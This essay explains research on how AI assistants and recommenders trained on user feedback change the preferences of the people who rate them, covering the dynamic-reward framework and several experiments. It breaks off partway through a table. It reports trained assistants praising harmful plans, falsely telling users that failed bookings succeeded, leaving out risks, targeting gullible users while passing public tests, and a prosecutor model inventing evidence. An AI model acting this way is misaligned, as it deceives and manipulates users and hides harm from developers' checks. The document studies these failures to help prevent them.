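# Scoring AI assistants by what the user would have wanted without the conversation

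## Background: the user who judges the assistant can be changed by it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained partly on people's judgements of their answers. The person judging an answer has usually just read it, and reading it may have changed what they want. A high score can then mean that the assistant helped them or that it made them easier to please. One proposed remedy is to judge the assistant's work by the preferences the user would have had without the conversation.

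Suppose a woman missed her brother's birthday dinner without telling him. She opens a chat with an assistant because she wants to apologise and can't find the words. The assistant replies that she had an exhausting week, that nobody owes an explanation for needing rest, and that her brother could have called. She adds details, and the assistant takes her side on each one. After eight exchanges, she no longer wants to write to him and thinks that, if anything, he should write to her. She gives the assistant a sincere thumbs-up.

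A woman opened a chat wanting an apology written, and none was. The assistant had failed at the one thing she came for, but by the time she closed the chat, she thought this was the best advice she'd had in months. Should the assistant be scored by what she wanted at the start or by what she thought at the end?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people each recall a real conflict from their own life and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two versions of an assistant. One version was sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed whatever the user had done, and the other was less accommodating. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher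 in quality and were more willing to use it again. Because the experiment had no group without a conversation, the half point measures only the difference between the two versions, either of which may also have changed people's initial willingness to repair the relationship.

### Where the score comes from

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't yet make it a useful assistant. People then judge the model's answers. Typically, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and users add judgements by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements so that it can score answers no person has read. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the assistant's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant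 to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that developers now also use synthetic data generated from written specifications of how the model should behave, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

The reinforcement learning step usually scores one answer at a time. Training on whole conversations is harder because the user's next message depends on what the assistant just said, so it can't be taken from old chats. Having live people reply is expensive, and a half-trained model might harm them, so researchers often use a user simulator, which is a model that plays the user.

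In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave a user simulator a short statement of the user's goal, such as rewriting a text concisely, and had it talk with the assistant for at most five exchanges. Two other language models then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average became the reward. In a test with 283 people, an assistant trained against a model that was only instructed to act like a user won 51% of comparisons with its earlier version, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. The stated goal stayed fixed in both cases, so the judging models scored the assistant against it throughout, whether or not a real user would still have held that goal by the end.

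With real people the timing of the judgement matters more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, sort training methods by whose point of view supplies the score, and at what moment:

- A developer can ask the user beforehand what she wants, and score everything that follows against her answer.
- The user can rate each reply as it arrives. Her verdict on the third reply then comes from someone whom the first two may already have moved.
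- She can rate the whole conversation once it is over. This is a *post-conversation rating*: she makes it with whatever preferences she has at that point.
- An outside annotator can compare finished answers. The annotator never had the user's problem, but reads each answer before judging it, so a persuasive answer can work on the annotator too.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and the flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Those users may have got what they came for, or their standards may have shifted during the conversation. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no record of how the same people would have rated a different answer.

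### Wants, beliefs and moods

The woman in the invented case changed her mind about writing to her brother, which could have happened in several ways. She may have come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that he had forgotten the dinner himself, which is a change of belief. She may have worked herself into a temper that will be gone by morning, which is a change of mood. Or she may care less than she did about being on good terms with him. Only this last change is clearly a *preference shift*, a change in what a user wants. A preference shift is *induced* when the system causes it.

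Philosophers and economists distinguish derived preferences, which depend on beliefs about what leads to what, from fundamental ones, which don't. Suppose she cares about her brother as much as ever, but now thinks a week of silence will mend things faster than an apology. Only her derived preference has changed. She could also lose interest in the apology because a fundamental preference changed, and her thumbs-up would look the same in both cases.

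Sharma and colleagues draw a similar distinction with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe, falsely, that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or the person might know the facts but adopt, under pressure in the conversation, a value judgement that isn't really theirs, such as that economic needs should override environmental protection. The conversation might also change what the person does without changing their beliefs or values, if they ask the assistant to draft a public comment and send one that doesn't express their position.

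Separating these in practice is hard, as an experiment on book shopping shows. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles first, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who searched. Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. Among people who had used a persuading chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points.

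The chatbot probably changed most of these people's view of which book would be a good read, not their desire for one. Learning about the sponsorship had little effect on them, but the researchers disclosed it without correcting what the chatbot had said about the books. The tactics most closely associated with successful persuasion were caveats about the unsponsored titles and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them, so many participants may have kept a poor opinion of the alternatives. The second choice was also between the book and a dollar, so participants could not swap one book for another.

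Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can use feedback to separate these factors cleanly. The usual methods for learning what people want take behaviour largely at face value, so they may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. These methods recover a blend of preferences, beliefs, moods and mistakes. Carroll and colleagues call this blend the person's *cognitive state*, and would rather not count every change in it as a change in what the person values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, but her tastes haven't changed. Even if the factors could be separated perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whether to score an answer by the beliefs the user holds or by the beliefs she would hold if she knew the facts.

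Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single "true" set of preferences lies behind all this variation. They also point to earlier results that, in general, no method can learn a person's biases from their behaviour, and removing those biases would require learning them first.

### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over *H* steps:

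E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H) ]

The same *R* scores every step, so the person behind the scores has to stay the same from beginning to end. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩:

- *S*, the states of the world outside the person's head. In the invented case these would include the transcript so far and whether the woman has written to her brother.
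- Θ, a set of reward parameters. Each θ in it stands for one cognitive state the person could be in.
- *A*, the actions open to the AI, such as its possible replies.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the joint transition function. A single reply can change the world and the person together.
- Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), a family of reward functions, one for each θ. Two of them may score the very same step differently.

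Carroll and colleagues consider folding θ into the state to get back to a single reward function. They find that somebody would still have to decide which θ evaluates each step, because the combined function would take both the old θ and the new one as inputs. Using the current θ is one of eight answers they compare. They also prove that any DR-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP once someone has fixed a rule for scoring whole trajectories, so the hard part is choosing that rule.

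In some settings the choice makes no difference. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when Rθ scores every step, including steps when the person is in another state. θ is reachable if it has some chance of occurring under at least one policy. If one policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ, all the possible versions of the person agree on it, so the AI may as well follow it. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*.

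The smallest example in the paper concerns Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 points to a step on which the system does nothing and −100 to a step on which it shows him such content. Influenced Bob gives −100 and 100. Over three steps the totals come out like this:

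| Policy | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy content | 30 | −300 |
| Always show it | −300 | 300 |

Each Bob would choose the policy that the other likes least. Multiplying all of influenced Bob's scores by a thousand wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because neither Bob's ranking would change. Adding the two Bobs' scores would produce a winner, but this assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which philosophers and economists dispute.

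Most readers will side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with identical numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, while energised Diana wants them even for the times when she is tired. Many people would lean towards the influenced Diana, or at least hesitate. Since the two cases are the same DR-MDP, any reason to judge them differently must come from outside the mathematics.

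Carroll and colleagues open their paper with an example that falls between the two. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Refusing would respect her earlier request but override her present one, and ordering would do the reverse. We can't tell from the story what kind of change this is. Alice may be having a bad evening, her doctor may have given her good news, or she may have decided that enjoying her food is worth the risk.

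In a second version of the story, the assistant contributes to the change in Alice. Its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health scored better than continually encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she drifts back to eating badly. She ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help. Her request for fast food and her rating may both be identical in the two versions.

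The counterfactual proposal scores the assistant by the *counterfactual baseline*, the preferences Alice would have had by that point if its conversations with her had not taken place. If she would have come to want fast food anyway, ordering it scores well. If she wants it only because the assistant soothed her, ordering it scores badly, because without the conversations she would still want the assistant to refuse.

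## How ordinary training rewards changing the user

In the second version of Alice's story, the assistant soothed her because its developer had trained it on her future satisfaction, which soothing raised. This can happen without anyone intending it. It depends on whether the user's earlier or later state supplies the score, and most training methods use one or the other without anyone having chosen it.

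### Real-time and final reward

Suppose that each step gets its score from the cognitive state the person is in at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. In their notation, the aim is to maximise

E[ Rθ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + Rθ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + Rθ_H−1(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H) ]

Under *final reward*, the state θ_H in which the person ends up scores the whole sequence, including steps that happened while she was in another state:

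E[ Rθ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + Rθ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + Rθ_H(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H) ]

Both have some merit. The person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it, and people often judge better in hindsight. But the AI can raise the total by acting in ways that change θ.

Bob's scores show how. He starts out natural, so the first step of conspiracy content earns −100, but each later one earns 100 because influenced Bob judges it. Doing nothing earns 10 a step. The real-time totals then depend on the *horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward:

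| Horizon | Never show conspiracy content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

From a horizon of three steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. (An appendix table in the paper lists influence as optimal for Bob at every horizon, which fits neither these values nor the paper's main text.)

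Final reward is even more permissive, because it never counts natural Bob's objection. Even if the system acts only once, when it shows Bob conspiracy content, influenced Bob scores it 100, while natural Bob would have given it 10 for doing nothing.

A defender of real-time reward could answer that natural Bob's numbers must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad for him, his objection should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one, and then influencing him would never increase the total reward. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could raise his own numbers for the same reason. Natural Bob would then have to raise his again, and the two would keep raising their numbers forever.

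In another example from the same paper, a person's original and influenced selves both prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. Her original self gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences her, while her influenced self gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, and influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours a policy that both selves oppose, only because the influenced self rates everything 20 points higher. An assistant would also earn more reward by making its user a more generous rater, even if it did nothing else for her.

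Developers who train recommender systems by reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward, because they usually reward some measure of engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. A developer could train an assistant similarly by collecting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply and maximising the sum over the conversation, although Carroll and colleagues did not know this to be common practice when they wrote. Training only on a rating given after the conversation would come close to maximising final reward.

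The usual method, in which annotators compare finished answers, is harder to classify because the classification depends on what counts as a step. A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens. If each token counts as a step, the annotator judges the answer after the whole sequence has influenced her, so the method resembles final reward. If the whole answer counts as one step, the method optimizes only one step ahead, which is a third kind of objective called *myopic reward*.

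These matches depend on idealised assumptions. The record the AI sees would have to show what state the rater was in, people in the same state would have to react alike, and training would have to cover the states users will be in. In practice, a reward model blends the judgements of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues expect this blend to reward influence too, because the procedure doesn't ensure that it weights those states correctly.

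### Influence incentives and long horizons

To say that a system has influenced someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. Under this policy the person still passes through a sequence of cognitive states, and because chance can play a part, there is a probability distribution over such sequences:

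P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

They call this distribution the *natural reward evolution*. It formalizes the *natural preference shift*, which is how a user's preferences would evolve without the system. A policy influences the user if it produces a different distribution from this one. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy influences the user.

An objective creates an influence incentive only if every optimal policy changes the person's development, because otherwise the developer could pick an optimal policy that doesn't. The change can be good or bad. A tutoring program that makes a pupil enjoy algebra influences her in this sense. The influence also doesn't have to increase the system's reward. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for behaving as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to change people. Every optimal policy then changes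 them, so the objective creates an influence incentive.

Bob's case suggests a pattern in which influence costs something at first and repays it later, so that a long enough horizon makes it worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens under real-time reward in a restricted class of DR-MDPs:

- The DR-MDP is finite, and the person has exactly two cognitive states, uninfluenced and influenced. She starts uninfluenced.
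- Nothing happens by chance, so each action has one definite result.
- The only way to influence her is to take a particular action in a particular state that the AI can reach.
- Once influenced, she can never return to her earlier state.

Let r̄₁ be the long-run average reward per step that some policy earns once the person is influenced. Let r̄₀ be the highest average that any policy can earn without ever influencing her. If

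r̄₁ − r̄₀ > ε

for some positive ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon.

The proof constructs a policy that goes to the state where influence is possible, takes the influencing action, and then earns r̄₁ on average. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost along the way is lost only once. After that, the policy's advantage over any non-influencing policy grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually exceeds that loss.

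The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system stops, but similar arithmetic applies to him. Influencing him loses 110 points on the first step, where he gives −100 instead of 10, and gains 90 on each later step. If influenced Bob gave conspiracy content only 11 points instead of 100, the gain would be 1 point per step, and influence would raise the total only over a horizon of at least 112 steps. The horizon needed therefore depends on the ratings. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and a real training run may never find one.

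### User tampering in recommender systems

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines whether training can find such a policy. The paper uses the term *user tampering* for a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions, as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

Developers usually build recommenders whose state is largely a record of the user's recent clicks and whose reward depends on clicks. The user's interests don't appear in either. Two students may have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet the first student is more likely to read an article on federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's interests to the model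 as a hidden variable and map which variables affect which. In one causal chain, a recommendation affects the user's interests, which affect her later clicks and so the reward. They call tampering *learnable* if the recommender can earn more reward by pushing her interests in some direction through this chain. This is narrower than an influence incentive, because changes that are only a side effect don't count.

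User tampering can be learnable without occurring. To decide whether it has occurred, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the policy that training produced with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies differ in any state, the recommender *exploits* user tampering. This comparison keeps the recommender's actions but removes their influence on preferences, whereas the inaction policy of Carroll and colleagues removes the actions altogether.

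Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of simulated user. The most left-wing kind starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to 75%. This effect is a heavily simplified version of findings from studies of polarisation on social media. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring, in a simple version that provably converges to the best policy.

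The recommender learned to tamper with every kind of user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing how they reacted to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. For the most left-wing user, showing a right-wing article initially loses 0.3 expected clicks, while at the 75% limit each left-wing article gets 0.35 more than it would have at the start.

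Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how strongly real readers would react. It does show that an ordinary learning method will learn to polarise readers when doing so increases its reward, even though the reward doesn't measure their opinions.

Researchers had already proposed remedies for a related problem, in which an AI corrupts its own reward function. Most of these don't work for recommenders, because they require that the person's true preferences not affect what the AI observes next, and a recommender can't learn without observing how users respond. One remedy that would work in principle is to model the user's preferences at the outset and reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts, instead of the engagement it actually gets. But if a user later became interested in politics on her own, she would still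 see few political articles, because the model would be out of date. To keep it current, the developer would need to know how her interests would have changed without the recommender's influence.

### Short-sighted training

If long horizons make influence pay, an obvious remedy is to shorten them. Myopic reward takes this as far as it will go and counts only the present step:

E[ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

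This protects natural Bob, because showing him conspiracy content now loses the system 110 points and no later step makes up for it. It doesn't protect an influenced Bob. He gives 100 to more conspiracy content and −100 to a pause, so a myopic system keeps him influenced.

Short horizons can also create incentives that long ones would remove. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher immediate reward from a user who still trusts the recommendations, but it disillusions her and lowers later rewards. A recommender with a horizon of one step therefore does best by showing her clickbait, while one with a longer horizon does better with ordinary news until the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and that this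 worked.

They distinguish three effects of a short horizon, two that discourage influence and one that encourages it. Training that covers five steps can't find a way of changing someone that takes ten. A short horizon may also leave too little time for influence to gain more reward than it first loses, as with Bob. But it leaves out any losses that come later, as with clickbait.

All three appear in a constructed case. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influencing the person earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, and so on down into negative numbers. At a horizon of one step, the system can't influence her. From two to five steps it can, but influencing her earns less than doing nothing. From six to fifteen steps influence is the best policy, and from sixteen steps doing nothing is better again.

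A recommender on a real platform could influence users in many ways at once, and each would start to increase its reward at a different horizon. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might let the recommender learn to make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues offer this only as a hypothetical, but it is a good reason not to expect any one horizon to be safe.

### When short-sighted training isn't short-sighted

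A developer who does choose a short horizon may still not get one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experiments that show this problem. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. A news recommender that predicts clicks can change its inputs by driving away readers who are hard to predict, or by changing what the remaining readers like. Either way, its accuracy goes up without it getting any better at predicting its original readers. The shift isn't always a fault, since a collision warning is meant to make collisions rarer.

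Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. Short-sighted training leaves the incentive to change users present but is meant to keep it hidden. Whether it stays hidden depends on the learning algorithm, and they devised two very simple tests of this.

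In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The program fails if it learns to make the worse prediction now to get an easier task later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

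| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more on the present step and lowers its reward on the next step by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the training to count only the present reward, so the agent should defect. Cooperating is the failure here because it represents changing the environment now to get more reward later.

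Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Adding *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the results. Each learner's objective still covered only the present step, but learners often came to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals. A learner that happens to cooperate leaves itself better off on the next step, so it tends to score well in the comparison and be copied.

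This can't be the whole explanation, because failures occurred even when the procedure compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the cause is a correlation between successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier, so its present reward tends to be higher. To test this, they tried Q-learning without a population, again counting only the present reward. When they fixed the opening position and gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, it failed in 10 of 30 runs, ending up mostly cooperating. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

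The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, uses as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. In both tests this brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of only ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating.

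Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned only to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of readers change faster and their interests shift faster and further. Typically, only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, and below that, population-based training shifted readers less than ordinary training did.

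In this setting, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift that population-based training caused, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the service diverge, so the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another. They had built the shift in readers into the simulation, so the finding is the difference between the two kinds of training, which used the same performance measure.

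Long-term planning can also come from the measure a system is built to maximize. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. It picked one video at a time, but each prediction included the effect of that video on the rest of the session. The developer deploys this recommender, collects data on how long sessions now last, retrains the predictor and deploys again. Carroll and colleagues show that each round is equivalent to a step in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users change in the meantime, and that platforms usually rearrange the results for variety.

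Neither argument depends on features specific to news or video. A developer might train an assistant on one reply at a time but score each reply by whether the user came back the following week. Or she might train several versions and keep the one with the most returning users. Both procedures have the same structure as the recommender cases, although those experiments didn't involve assistants.

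### Influence within a single step

Training that really is short-sighted can still change people's preferences a lot. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users in some regions chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more reward by serving them. A recommender trained over a long horizon drove nearly everyone towards one spot. A myopic recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly. Its objective didn't depend on where they ended up, so the movement was a side effect of choosing the most engaging items at each step.

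The long-horizon recommender earned 7.49 points of engagement per user when its choices were scored by the preferences users had at each moment, but −0.08 when the same choices were scored by the preferences users started with. The myopic recommender also lost most of its score, which fell from 5.71 to 1.99. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender trained over a long horizon would act on its incentive to change users, so the gaps may not be the same size on real platforms.

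The timing of ratings creates a further problem for assistants. The formula for myopic reward uses θₜ, the person's state before the reply, but people rate a reply after reading it, when they may already be in state θₜ₊₁. For Bob, this changes the result from −100 to 100. Training on one reply at a time removes the gain from preparing the user for later replies, but a reply can still raise its own score by changing the person who is about to rate it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works this way. The assistant picks up something about the user's state of mind and shapes a single reply to win her approval, without planning further ahead.

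## What assistants learned from simulated users' feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what an assistant learns when it is trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Companies have reasons to train on real users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect and track how much people like the product. But some of this feedback is *gameable*, meaning that the assistant can make it positive by harmful means such as flattery, concealment or manipulation.

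The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Training then ran in rounds:

- The assistant talked to a sample of simulated users, writing one or two replies to each.
- A language model playing the user rated every reply from 1 to 10.
- The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
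- A training procedure called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same question, which suits thumbs data.

They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the procedure comes close to maximising real-time reward over a horizon of one or two replies.

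### Four settings

In *therapy-talk*, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, smoking, theft or violence and wanted encouragement to carry on, which the assistant learned to give. One user, a pharmacist who spent much of her salary on lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medication from her pharmacy to sell. The trained assistant praised the plan and advised her on how to do it unnoticed.

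In *booking-assistance*, the user asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the assistant reported the error, and it learned to avoid reporting it. Often it told them the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as if it had never tried to book, or it questioned the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

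In *action-advice*, the user was wondering whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or skipping medication. One user's colleague had suggested online bingo as a way to unwind, and the user worried that it might lead to worse gambling. After the assistant replied, a model estimated the probability that the user would go ahead, and the simulation used that probability to pick the decision at random. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

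In *political-questions*, users asked about contested topics in a way that revealed their politics. The assistant already tended to agree with them, and it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It also spread between settings. An assistant trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings too. Williams and colleagues found similar harm with three sizes of Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. The largest has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

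The researchers also trained assistants on conversations of up to ten replies, since theory predicts more manipulation over longer horizons. The assistants did not become much more harmful than they had with one or two replies. Training was unstable at that length, so they suspect their method was too weak to find long-term strategies.

### Two users in a hundred

Many people in therapy would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users. Gameable overspenders wanted to hear that their spending was fine, while other overspenders wanted the assistant to tell them to stop. The assistant also saw notes on each user's character, which described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the assistant. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful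 habits and give everyone else proper advice.

The assistant could identify gameable users without reading that they were gullible. In one variant, the notes on gameable users mentioned something red, such as a lucky armband, and the notes on other users mentioned something blue, and the assistant learned to use the colour to tell them apart. In another variant, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the assistant could distinguish them only by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the rest.

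Such targeting is hard to detect. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, even in the assistants trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy-talk assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety-training examples into every round, where they made up as much as three quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, but it improved the assistant's scores on the public tests. A developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was gone.

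They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They gave it a plain instruction in one version and a long list of principles in another. In a third, it rated harm from 1 to 5 and discarded anything above 2. A fourth version used the discarded conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

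The filter had a different effect in booking-assistance. GPT-4o-mini could see the failed tool calls and had been told that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise this as harmful. A real user would also be less likely to notice being talked out of a booking than to notice a missing reservation.

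Getting the assistant to reason about its own motives hardly helped. Given a private scratchpad and told to question its goals, the therapy-talk assistant almost always argued that its harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme test where, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill this particular user, only one of 20 sampled replies advised against taking it. An assistant like this is unlikely to give developers a reliable answer about what a user would have wanted without the conversation.

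### Later experiments with simulated listeners

Training on ratings rewards an assistant for changing people only when the change improves the rating. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded the change itself. They used criminal cases that London's Old Bailey court heard between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak, and another model played the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

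μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting and μ₃ is the probability after the third turn.

With a juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 0.1, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised it by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 afterwards. The model also went from making up about one claim per case to more than six. Logical argument also went with larger changes in the juror's belief, so honest methods could work too, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods. The models got worse at recognising made-up claims as false during training, so they may not have been lying deliberately every time. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few clean examples and a penalty for unacceptable methods. Training a model to spot fabrications didn't reliably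 make it more honest.

All these experiments use a model in place of a person, and the choice of model matters. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied dialogue planners, programs that choose the next move in a conversation with a goal, such as bargaining over a price or asking for a donation. Each run used three language models, one to speak for the planner, one to play the user and one to judge the result. The researchers swapped these models and measured how similar the planners' strategies were, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. In the bargaining task, similarity fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 when they changed the simulated user, but was between 0.6 and 0.8 when they changed only one of the other models.

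Giving the simulated users a range of personalities didn't stop the planners from overusing a few strategies, and often made the overuse worse. When Huang and colleagues added inappropriate moves to the options, the planners used threats, deception and coercion more often as training went on.

The harms that Williams and colleagues found depend partly on how they designed their simulated users. They told the model playing the booking user that the user doesn't like errors, and the assistant learned to hide errors. They accept that their simulated feedback isn't typical of real users, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority, because the assistant can learn to identify that minority. They ran no experiments with real users.

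### Would the counterfactual baseline have caught these failures?

One can see what the counterfactual baseline would add by scoring the same outcome twice, first by the user's preferences after the conversation and then by the preferences they would have had without it. The *shift term* is the first score minus the second. When it is zero, training is the same with either score.

| What the assistant did | Did the user's preferences change? | Would the baseline lower the score? |
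|---|---|---|
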